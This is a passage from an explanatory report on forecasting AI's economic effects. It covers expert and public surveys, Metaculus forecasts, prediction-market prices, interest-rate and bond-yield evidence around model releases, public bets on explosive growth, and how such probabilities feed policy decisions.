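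The forecasts for particular occupations are harder to use. Karger and colleagues asked participants which occupations would grow by 2030 and found no relationship between the economists' answers and a widely used measure of how many of an occupation's tasks language models can speed up. The economists' rankings hardly changed when they assumed rapid AI progress. In that scenario, they expect manual and industrial jobs to shrink to 8% of the labor force by 2050 and office and analytical jobs to stay at about 20%. They may expect robots to have a large effect, or they may be assuming that the long decline of factory work will continue.

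### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Better tests of AI systems should narrow the differences between forecasters if they disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, but won't help much if they disagree about what capable AI does to an economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tried to measure this and reached the opposite conclusion.

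Their method uses each person's forecasts with and without rapid AI progress. The person's overall forecast should be the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each scenario, as in the first section's example.

The economists' views on capability make little difference to their growth forecasts because they typically expect rapid progress to add only about 0.9 points to growth. Their typical figures are a 14% chance of rapid progress, 3.3% growth if it happens and 2.5% growth overall, which implies growth of about 2.4% without it. The middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, and moving from the bottom of that range to the top adds 0.12 points to the growth forecast. If two economists agree on a 14% chance of rapid progress, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 6%, their forecasts differ by 0.42 points.

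Disagreement about AI capabilities would matter much more among people who expect a larger effect on growth. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 30% growth, raising the probability of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% adds 3.7 points to their growth forecast. Cunningham could therefore be right about the wider public debate even if Karger and colleagues are right about these economists, who mostly agree that even very capable AI would add about a point to growth.

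Karger and colleagues also asked participants for 10th and 90th percentile forecasts of GDP growth and participation, and fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers. They then worked out what those answers implied about a world without rapid progress. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, were incoherent because the person's overall range was too narrow for their scenario forecasts. For example, an economist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 8% growth with it and 2% without it, has an average forecast of 3.2%. Her uncertainty about the scenario alone amounts to a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so an overall range of 2% to 4.5% would be too narrow.

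The study's design overstates how much of the disagreement is about economics. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, but many of the forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may disagree about the next 20 years of progress, and the method counts that as disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one person may picture AI slightly better than a good office worker while another pictures AI that far surpasses every scientist. Karger and colleagues say their conclusion assumes that participants understood the scenarios in roughly the same way.

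The economic forecasts also reflect disagreements that have little to do with AI. An economist who expects immigration to fall sharply will forecast lower growth in every scenario. Such disagreements widen the spread of forecasts within each scenario, even if everyone agrees on what AI does.

### Two groups at Anthropic's survey

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion closer to Cunningham's in *The AI expectations gap*. In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and to the 10,980 American adults in the survey described earlier. Ninety-one percent of the staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with only 5% of US workers.

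Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, by CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), describes the slopes of the two groups' regression lines as nearly identical. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in what they expect AI to do, rather than in how they think the labor market works.

The two studies can both be right about their own data, because an average relationship can hide large individual disagreements. If each extra 10 percentage points of work that people expect AI to do raised expected unemployment by 1 point in both groups, staff, who on average expect AI to do 75% of their work, would expect unemployment 4.7 points higher than US workers, who on average expect 28%. That gap would come entirely from their beliefs about AI. But two members of the same group who both answer 50% might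 still expect unemployment of 5% and 15%. Sacher and colleagues compared the slopes, while Karger and colleagues compared individuals, who disagree more within each group than the groups do with one another.

The choice of groups matters just as much. The staff of an AI company and the public have very different views of AI, so when a survey includes both, a large part of the variation in their answers is bound to concern capabilities. Economists with similar training differ less about AI, so their disagreements on other subjects stand out more.

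The studies also differ in how they separate views about AI's capabilities from views about economics. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of US adults said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI. According to a summary on the PyTorch Korea forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), beliefs about time savings contribute the most to the gap between the two groups' growth forecasts. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, two people who agreed on what AI could do but not on how much time it saves would count as disagreeing about economics. Sacher and colleagues treat the same difference as part of how people experience AI.

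Some of the gap may reflect differences in people's current jobs rather than in their expectations. The questions concern people's own work, and AI can already do more of a programmer's job than a cleaner's. Anthropic's staff also see unusually heavy use of AI. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, by August 2026 the AI agents running inside the company were working six times as many hours as its employees.

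The samples differ as well. Morning Consult, a polling company, drew the public sample from people who had signed up for online surveys and weighted it to match the adult population. The staff survey was an unweighted internal poll. Between 12% and 21% of the public sample answered "don't know" on each question, and the analysis leaves them out. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". If the people who said "don't know" tend to expect less of AI, leaving them out makes the public look more optimistic than it is.

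Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells AI systems and benefits if investors and governments believe that people who doubt AI's effects just haven't used it enough. Its staff may gain from higher expectations too, though they may also know things outsiders don't. Sacher and colleagues stress that the staff's answers are not the company's forecast. Karger and colleagues received funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that also funds work on AI risks but doesn't sell AI.

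### One public, two growth forecasts

The public's growth forecast depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, members of the public forecast growth of 2.4% a year for 2025–29. Sacher and colleagues instead ran people's survey answers through the company's economic model. Among the 3,259 people who were asked about 2030 and answered all the necessary questions, the median implied growth rate for that year was 5.4%. The researchers repeated the survey in September with 7,613 people and got 5.6%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap with Karger and colleagues' figure.

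One figure is a five-year average and the other covers only the last year, but the difference in method probably matters more. People who answer a direct question about GDP see past growth rates and can stay close to them. Those who answer questions about their own work may not realize that their answers imply growth twice as fast, and they might reject the 5.4% if they saw it.

Asking people about familiar things helps because they know more about their own jobs than about GDP. But the result also depends on the model, which Anthropic acknowledges leaves out business cycles, policy responses and possible disruptions to spending and financial markets. Economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about whether the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed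 up research.

The staff's median answers imply growth of 17.1% in 2030, a rate that would double the economy in less than four and a half years. This figure and the 5.4% both come from putting people's answers through the same model, so the difference between them doesn't show whether the two groups disagree about economics. Only the question about unemployment, which people answered directly, provides evidence on that.

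### Panels that keep asking

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers every month for three years. It is designed to show whether people revise their forecasts as evidence arrives, which a one-time survey can't do. Karger and colleagues describe it as a dynamic alternative to surveys like theirs. Repeating questions can show whether experts revise their forecasts in small steps, as recession forecasters do, or change their minds quickly. It also lets organizers score short-run forecasts while waiting for the long-run outcomes.

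Scenario questions in such panels need careful wording because no official statistic records whether AI progress was "moderate". Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge best matched reality. Organizers could instead ask what share of experts will choose each scenario, and the answers can differ greatly. Suppose a forecaster is sure that three of ten judges will pick slow progress, six moderate and one rapid. Her shares are 30%, 60% and 10%, but her probability that the panel settles on moderate is 100%. A reader who mistook the shares for probabilities would wrongly conclude that she gave rapid progress a 10% chance.

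The Clark Center has asked its panel of leading US economists whether AI adoption will substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most of the economists agreed that AI would raise productivity but were uncertain by how much. The panelists only say whether they agree with a statement, so the polls produce no growth forecast. An economist who expects AI to add 0.3 percentage points a year to growth and one who expects 1.5 might give the same answer, depending on what each means by "substantially".

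Forecasting websites are a third kind of panel, where anyone can take part and update their forecasts at any time. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines its users' forecasts about US jobs. The median forecast is that overall employment will rise 1% by 2027, then fall to 0.5% below its starting level by 2030 and 4% below by 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will rise over roughly the same decade, though its method can't produce a slump.

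The forecast for 2035 is more pessimistic than it looks, because the population will probably grow. In November 2026 about 59.3% of American adults had a job. If the adult population grows by 3% by 2035 while employment falls by 4%, that share will drop to about 55%. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect 58.3% participation and 5% unemployment in 2050, which means that 55.4% of adults would have jobs. The Metaculus forecasters seem to expect a similar change about 15 years earlier.

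The forecasters also expect the unemployment rate for new graduates to nearly double between 2025 and 2035, and the working week to shorten by about two hours. They expect median wages to rise even as jobs disappear. They predict the largest job losses among lawyers, software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives, whom researchers also rate as highly exposed to AI. But the forecasters disagree with some of the researchers' ratings. They expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs, because they think parents and schools will want a person in the classroom, and they expect robots to take over warehouse jobs that researchers consider safe.

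The forecasters give reasons for expecting most of the fall after 2030. One notes that the number of photo-processing workers took five years to halve after digital cameras had made the job nearly obsolete. Another expects many jobs to survive until 2030 because they still include a task that needs a person, and expects AI to be able to do those tasks by 2035. Several say they are extremely uncertain about the longer run, partly because governments might restrict AI.

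Combined forecasts are more accurate on average than individual ones, as Metaculus says, but this doesn't show that its users are more accurate than economists. Its users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AI to replace many jobs may be more inclined to spend time on a site about automation. The forecasts for 2027 will offer an early test, though a rise of 1% is close to what extending the trend would give.

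### The 2030 scenarios in late 2026

Some of what the economists were asked to imagine for 2030 has already happened. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length had reached up to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

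In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. The best models now succeed half the time on tasks that take 27 hours, or more than three working days, so AI appears to have passed the software part of that scenario about four years early. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all jobs that take five days, or about 40 hours. If the trend continues, the best models will succeed half the time at that length by early 2027. Succeeding almost every time will take longer, since any model is less reliable on longer tasks.

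The match isn't exact, because METR's tasks have checkable answers, while a freelance customer may want something vague or change the request halfway through. METR also didn't test whether robots can unload dishwashers. Participants had to judge each scenario on balance across software, research, creative work and robotics, and progress could be rapid in one area and slow in another. But the economists gave a 38.6% chance to a scenario that AI has already surpassed in the area where its abilities are easiest to measure. They probably underestimated progress, as superforecasters and the public had done in earlier contests.

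Correcting that error would change their economic forecasts only modestly. The economists expect labor productivity to grow by 2.0% a year up to 2030 with slow AI progress, 2.5% with moderate progress and 3.2% with rapid progress. Weighting these figures by their scenario probabilities gives 2.4%. If they ruled out slow progress and kept the relative odds of the other two, they would give moderate progress a 77% chance and rapid progress 23%, and the weighted figure would rise to about 2.7%. An extra quarter of a point a year would be valuable, but it is far from explosive growth. To forecast explosive growth, the economists would have to expect rapid AI progress to have a much larger effect on the economy.

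### Base rates or a shared anchor

The forecasts for this decade cluster tightly around past trends, which may mean only that participants relied on base rates, the frequencies of past outcomes. This is usually a good habit, and large technologies have tended to affect productivity slowly. Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation shows the risk of predicting what will happen to jobs directly from what machines can do.

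Recent data also support caution. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, who leads economic research at Anthropic and worked on its survey, had seen no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with the company's AI than among other workers. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Anthropic staff gave survey answers that imply 17% growth by 2030, which is compatible with his view only if the change comes late and happens quickly.

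Economists most often give slow adoption as the reason for modest growth, but adoption has also been hard to predict. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares US firms' predictions of their own AI use with their actual use between 2023 and 2026. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and lately at about the expected rate. Economists who expected delays were therefore right at first, but firms' recent record gives no reason to assume that adoption will always fall short of expectations.

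The public's forecasts suggest anchoring. Economists, superforecasters and AI experts might each have reached 2.5% by studying the evidence, but it is hard to believe that 261 members of the public independently arrived at 2.4%. Karger and colleagues gave participants historical data along with the questions, and recent growth was 2.4%. The data would have helped people who didn't know the growth history, and O'Hagan also gives his experts a dossier before they make estimates. But it may also have pulled answers toward recent growth, as in his census exercise. Withholding the growth history from a random half of the participants would show how strong that pull is.

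The economists may also have kept their overall forecasts near familiar numbers, and thought about AI in detail only when given a scenario. Their conditional forecasts, weighted by the scenario probabilities, imply labor productivity growth of 2.4% up to 2030, but their median overall forecast was 2.0%, close to the recent rate of 1.9%. Similarly, the weighted forecasts imply that workers will use generative AI for 12.6% of their hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024, while the overall forecast was 10.1%. This evidence isn't conclusive, because medians taken across different people don't have to add up exactly.

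A simpler cause of some of the clustering is that the survey's headline figures are medians. An economist might give a 14% chance to growth of around 10% and otherwise expect 2.3%, give or take a point. Her median would be about 2.5%, the same as the survey's, but her average would be 3.4%. A finance ministry that saw only the median would not learn that she sees a 14% chance of a boom.

To bring out such views, Karger and colleagues also combined everyone's full probability distributions. For growth in 2025–29, the economists' combined 10th-to-90th percentile range was 0.7% to 4.6%, or 1.2% to 6.4% if AI progress is rapid. They disagree far more about 2050. With rapid progress, their 90th percentile for growth is 8.4%, and they see about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be working or looking for work. Based on these figures, the economists look much less confident that the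 future will resemble the past.

The growth forecasts up to 2030 probably come mostly from base rates, though anchoring may have lowered them by a few tenths of a percentage point. The argument for base rates is weaker for 2050, because nobody has data on economies in which AI does most of the work. The experts disagree about how closely such an economy would resemble those that adopted electricity.

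Labor force participation will provide an earlier check on the forecasts than growth. The median economist expected the participation rate to fall from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61.0% at the start of 2030. By November 2026 it had already fallen to 61.8%, half of the expected decline in less than two of the five years. At that pace, it would reach about 60.4% by 2030, between the economists' overall forecast and their forecast for rapid AI progress. Retirement and lower immigration could explain the speed of the decline. The unemployment rate fell over the past year and gives no sign of mass layoffs, but it excludes people who have stopped looking for work.

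## What market prices say about AI, growth and jobs

Unlike people who answer surveys, traders lose money when they are wrong. But Kalshi and Polymarket list few contracts that bear on AI's economic effects, and nearly all of them settle by early 2027. The prices below date from the first half of 2026. Most are calculated from the payouts on Kalshi's own listing, where a contract that pays 1.97 times the stake costs about 51 cents. The Polymarket price comes from Orrery's *Will US unemployment reach at least 5.0% in 2026?*, and the price of the one contract that runs to 2030 comes from Octagon AI, a website that analyzes Kalshi's markets.

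| Contract | Price | Trading | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment above 5% in 2026 (Kalshi) | 51 cents in March | $392,404 across all ten thresholds | January 2027 |
| Unemployment above 6% in 2026 (Kalshi) | 23 cents in March | Included above | January 2027 |
| Unemployment of at least 5% in 2026 (Polymarket) | 43 cents in April | $13,800 in open offers | January 2027 |
| More tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025 (Kalshi) | 70 cents in March | $937,174 | Early 2027 |
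| "Soft landing" at the end of 2026 (Kalshi) | 56 cents in March | $6,794 across four outcomes | Early 2027 |
| Unemployment above 9% before 2030 (Kalshi) | 82 cents in May, probably an error | 22 contracts in the latest trades | January 2030 |

The 2026 prices mostly reflect fear of an ordinary recession. According to an analysis in Asterisk (2026), traders' odds of a US recession that year rose from about 25% to 35% when the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and oil prices jumped. Kalshi's growth contracts cover only the current quarter or year, so their prices also mostly reflect ordinary recession risk.

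Prices on unemployment also moved a lot. *AI Employment Futures* (2026), a website that collects such prices, listed the first contract in the table at 37 cents in February. At the time, traders gave unemployment a 4% chance of exceeding 10% during the year. By November the rate was 4.0%. One year can't show that 51% was too high, but the Federal Reserve paper on Kalshi found signs that traders overprice high unemployment. The contract on unemployment above 10%, at 4 cents, was in the range where Kalshi's buyers lose more than 60% of their money on average, which would put the true chance below 2%.

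Small orders can move these prices. Visible offers on the Polymarket contract totaled $13,800, so an order for a few thousand dollars could have moved its price by several cents.

The contract that runs to 2030 is the closest real counterpart to the first section's question about unemployment above 8%. Its reported price of 82 cents can't be a sensible probability. US unemployment has exceeded 9% in only three episodes since 1948, and in February traders gave a 9% chance that it would pass 7% in 2026. The reported price may be for a contract with a lower threshold in the same series. If the price was correct, a trader who put the chance at 10% could have bought No at 18 cents and expected to collect 90 cents, so the cost of waiting doesn't explain why nobody did.

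Hardly anyone was trading the contract. Its price reached 90 cents without any trades, then fell to 82 cents when 22 contracts changed hands, for which buyers and sellers together put up $22. Asterisk's analysis found that among markets lasting at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, so the price of a contract with three and a half years to run and $22 of recent trading deserves very little trust.

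### Questions without a market

Neither exchange has a contract on labor's share of income, employment in particular occupations, or growth after 2030. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labor's share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 and almost one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Someone who expected this could buy the long-dated unemployment contract if they found a seller, but couldn't bet on labor's share or on unemployment among cognitive workers.

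The exchanges have markets on AI. Asterisk counted about $25 million of trading on which company will have the top model on a given date. Kalshi settles a weekly version using Arena, a website where users vote on which model's answer they prefer. These contracts provide almost no information about jobs.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* points out that many of the questions people most disagree about concern the distant future, are conditional or are hard to settle. Some forecasting sites ask them anyway, without real money. In February, *AI Employment Futures* reported that Metaculus users expected employment in the jobs most vulnerable to automation to fall 12% by 2030 and 67% by 2035. They also expected US unemployment of about 6.2% in 2027. On Manifold, a play-money market, the price implied a 44% chance that AI would visibly change the trend in unemployment or GDP by 2028.

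### The interest-rate argument

Bonds cover much longer periods. Governments sell some with maturities of 30 years or more, and investors trade them every day. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that bond yields should reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the economy.

Suppose a worker who earns $60,000 expects to earn $240,000 in 2040. An extra $1,000 would help her far more now than it would in 2040, so she saves less or borrows. If most people do the same, bond issuers have to offer a higher real (after-inflation) interest rate. Fear of extinction also raises real rates, because people save less if they doubt they will live to use the money.

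Economists summarize this in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is growth in consumption per person and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. *γ* measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. It is 1 under log utility, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed for traders. With *γ* at 1, impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the real rate is 3%. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15% a year, according to Moll and Imas. If investors were sure of 12% growth, the rate would be 13%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 8%.

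To test the link between real interest rates and growth, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure the real rate directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. This evidence is thin because the US data begin in 1999 and, by 2022, contained only four complete 20-year periods, which covered nearly the same years. Chow and colleagues also estimated real rates from professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries, and studied how rates respond to news about patents. Both tests gave similar results.

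In the post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations weren't showing up in interest rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

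The link between growth and interest rates may also be too loose to support either conclusion. The formula doesn't fit ordinary years well. Long-term Treasury yields averaged about 4.25% in 2023 and 2024, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025). With 2% inflation, the real rate was a little above 2%, while the example above gives 3% for normal growth. A different value for impatience would close the gap, but then we can't infer the growth investors expect from the level of rates without knowing how impatient they are. Earlier studies, many using short-term rates, also found only a modest or even negative relationship between rates and growth.

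Other objections concern the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings new goods, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, a dollar in 2040 could buy something that no amount of money can buy today. People might then want to save more, even if they expect to be much richer.

Interest rates also depend on who gets the income from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. In the model, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds fear for their wages and save more. Maresca had argued in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) that expecting transformative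 AI should push rates up well before it arrives. Whether AI raises or lowers rates therefore depends on assumptions that nobody has been able to test.

### Bond yields around AI releases

A direct test is to see how bonds move when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The July 2026 revision covers November 2022 to December 2025.

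For each release, they added up the daily changes in yields from 15 trading days before to 15 after, then did the same with 30 days on each side. The windows start early because some outsiders see a model before its release. To judge whether the changes could be due to chance, they measured yields around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a pattern this strong would appear by chance about 4% of the time with the shorter window and 13% with the longer one.

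Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus users' median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The declines in yields were concentrated around the 17, and with the shorter window, chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. The result holds when any single release is dropped, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse could also have moved yields.

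The simplest version of the saving argument predicts the opposite, that good news about AI should raise yields. Taken at face value, the results imply that each release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, a growth forecast of 2% would have fallen to about 0.5%, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi call the implied changes surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

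One possible explanation, from Maresca, is that bond buyers expect to lose from AI. Another is that AI makes rich people richer, and they save more of their income, which adds to the demand for safe bonds.

Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron offer a third explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth raises tax revenue far more than it raises government spending, which makes the debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. The effect would vanish if Congress used the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. The price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

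It is still unclear whether the pattern is real. Björkegren added models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models and rose by about 0.1 points around releases of open ones. The overall change was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts closer and those that moved them further away, although his sample and method differ from those of Andrews and Farboodi.

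The release windows also overlap heavily. The 16 releases in 2025 have 31-day windows that add up to almost 500 trading days, in a year with about 250. So the regression has to divide each day's movement among several releases, assuming that they all have the same effect. The study is decent evidence that something moves bond prices around AI releases, but it doesn't show whether investors expect faster growth.

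### What share prices can reveal

Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates because they depend on both interest rates and expected profits. Suppose a company earns $5 a share, investors want a return of 7% and they expect profits to grow by 2% a year. The share is worth 5/(0.07 − 0.02) = $100. If AI raised profit growth to 10% and the required return to 15%, the share would still be worth 5/(0.15 − 0.10) = $100. Chow and colleagues conclude that fast growth could push share prices either way, and that fear of extinction would push them down.

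AI companies' profits are also a poor guide to what happens to jobs. Suppose a firm pays $60,000 a year for an AI system to do the work of an employee who earned $100,000. If she never works again, total output is unchanged, and $100,000 moves from wages to profits. If she finds another job producing $80,000 of output, GDP rises by $80,000. The AI company earns $60,000 either way, so its share price doesn't show whether investors expect mass unemployment or a smooth transition.

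Share prices can reflect how much profit investors expect and which companies they expect to earn it, but their response to model releases is hard to detect. Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual movement in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several AI companies use, during most of the window around releases.

Companies' spending is a clearer sign of optimism. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending. In their model, the spending implies high expected GDP growth, with large uncertainty. But the managers who decide on the spending may be wrong, or may fear falling behind a rival more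 than wasting money.

### Public bets on explosive growth

Some people who disagree about AI have bet directly with each other rather than on an exchange. In August 2026, two skeptics, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, made the bet against 15% growth mentioned in the first section. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others took the other side. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms.

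MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a slump doesn't count. The bet uses Bureau of Economic Analysis figures and counts only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's $240,000, both adjusted for inflation. The bettors didn't set any money aside, so each side is trusting the other to pay.

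Someone betting on fast growth wins $4 or loses $1. If the chance of winning is *p*, the bet breaks even when 4*p* = 1 − *p*, or *p* = 20%. MacAskill should therefore think the chance is above 20% and Moll should think it is below, but Moll could believe it is 15% or 0.1% and still accept.

Even the boundary is uncertain, because bets on a boom carry the risk premium described earlier. If a dollar were worth half as much to the bettors after the boom, the break-even equation would become 2*p* = 1 − *p*, and the boundary would rise to 33%. But the bettors keep their money until the bet is settled, so waiting costs don't distort the odds as they do the prices of long-dated contracts.

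The threshold is so high that MacAskill's side could narrowly miss it even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. GDP grows 15% in 2030 in that scenario, but output per person would grow only 14.4% if the population grew by 0.5%. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) described a larger version of the bet at the same odds, in which Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side, and the economist Robin Hanson had joined Moll's.

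Others have bet on longer periods. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. One way Barnett can win is if world output exceeds its previous peak by 30% in a single year before 2043. Caplan offered to bet on the skeptical side himself, though he expects to lose an earlier AI bet to Barnett.

Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that Karnofsky wins, for $5,000, if AI dramatically changes the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan judges whether this has happened and doesn't have to rely on official figures. This helps if the statistics fail to capture an AI economy, but few strangers would trade on terms that let one side decide the outcome.

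### Do low prices refute the fast-growth forecasts?

Under the formula linking interest rates to growth, 12% growth would mean interest rates of 13%, and actual rates are far lower. Some take this as evidence against explosive growth from AI, because investors with trillions of dollars at stake could have priced it in. The usual reply is that a wrong price lasts when few traders can profit from correcting it.

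That reply works well for prediction contracts. In the April 2025 inflation market, for example, the few dollars to be made on 22 contracts wouldn't pay for the research.

It works less well for bonds. An investor who expects higher rates can borrow bonds, sell them and, if she is right, buy them back later for less. If the yield on a 30-year inflation-linked bond that pays everything at maturity rose from 2.5% to 4.5%, its price would fall by 44%. She could profit as soon as other investors started to expect the boom, even before it happened.

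To profit from yields, an investor who expects AI to speed up growth would have to know which way they will move. In Andrews and Farboodi's sample, someone who bet on rising yields before each AI model release would have lost money on average, even though AI kept improving. Under Maresca's model, the investor could be right about growth and still lose money. A few such investors also could not move the market on their own, because US government debt is worth about $32 trillion. The saving argument also assumes that ordinary people can borrow against their future income, but banks don't lend to a 30-year-old based on the salary she expects in an AI boom.

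Even if the formula is right, it is hard to infer small probabilities from yields. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that AI makes money worthless to them within ten years, whether through abundance or extinction, and otherwise expect a real rate of 3%. A bond that pays $100 in ten years would then sell for about $60 instead of $74, and its yield would be 5.3%. With a 5% chance, the yield would be 3.5%. A 20% chance of one year of 15% growth, with ordinary growth before and after, would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the yield.

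Low yields are therefore good evidence that most investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they are weak evidence against a one-in-twenty chance of it and hardly relevant to Moll's bet. A lasting rise in growth from 2% to the 4 or 5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable should be easier to see, because it would add two or three points to real yields. But yields on ten-year inflation-linked bonds rose by more than three points between late 2021 and late 2023, mostly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Anyone looking for signs of an AI boom in bond yields has to separate them from changes of that size with other causes.

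## Writing questions that a strategy can use

Some decisions about AI depend on probabilities too small to show up in bond yields. Suppose a government can spend $2 billion now on the databases, payment systems and staff of a large income-support scheme. If AI later puts millions of people out of work, having the scheme ready will avoid $20 billion in hardship and hurried emergency spending. Both figures are invented. If the chance of needing the scheme is *p*, building it avoids an average loss of $20*p* billion, so it is worth the $2 billion when *p* is above 10%.

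### Close to the line

Karger and colleagues found that economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 14.0%, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. If rapid progress always created the need for the scheme, and nothing else did, the expected gain from building it would be $0.8 billion using the economists' average (0.14 × 20 − 2) and about $0.5 billion using the superforecasters'. But the median in both groups was 10%, where building and not building are equally good. In February 2026, economists on the LEAP panel gave a median of 20% in a shortened version of the survey. The government's choice depends on which panel it consults and whether it uses the mean or the median. It should decide both before seeing the answers, so that officials can't pick the figure that supports the choice they already prefer.

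The threshold is based on a guess. If the scheme would avoid $15 billion instead of $20 billion, the threshold rises to 13.3%, which is between the superforecasters' average and the economists'.

A long-dated market price would not give a precise probability, because traders forgo the interest they could earn elsewhere while their money is tied up. If safe bonds pay 4% and the exchange pays no interest, a price of 14 cents on a four-year contract is consistent with any probability from 0% to 16%, before allowing for a risk premium.

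The survey asked about rapid progress, but the government needs the scheme only if many people lose their income. Someone who sees a 14% chance of rapid progress, a 50% chance of needing the scheme if it happens and a 3% chance otherwise should put the overall chance at 0.14 × 50% + 0.86 × 3%, or 9.6%, which is just below the line. Raising the 50% to 60% brings the total to 11%, which is above it. The economists' 14% can't decide the question without an estimate of how likely the scheme is to be needed if progress is rapid, which the survey didn't collect.

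### Checking that the parts add up

Breaking a forecast into conditional parts also allows a check on it, since the scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, should average to the overall one. In the survey, the economists' median forecast of growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.5% overall. If rapid progress has a 14% chance, growth in the other scenarios has to average

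(2.5 − 0.14 × 3.5) / 0.86 = 2.3%

The economists' actual medians were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.8% for moderate progress. Weighted by the probability of each scenario, they average 2.4%, which is a close but not exact fit.

That need not mean that anyone was inconsistent. In this invented panel, each economist's overall forecast follows correctly from her other three numbers:

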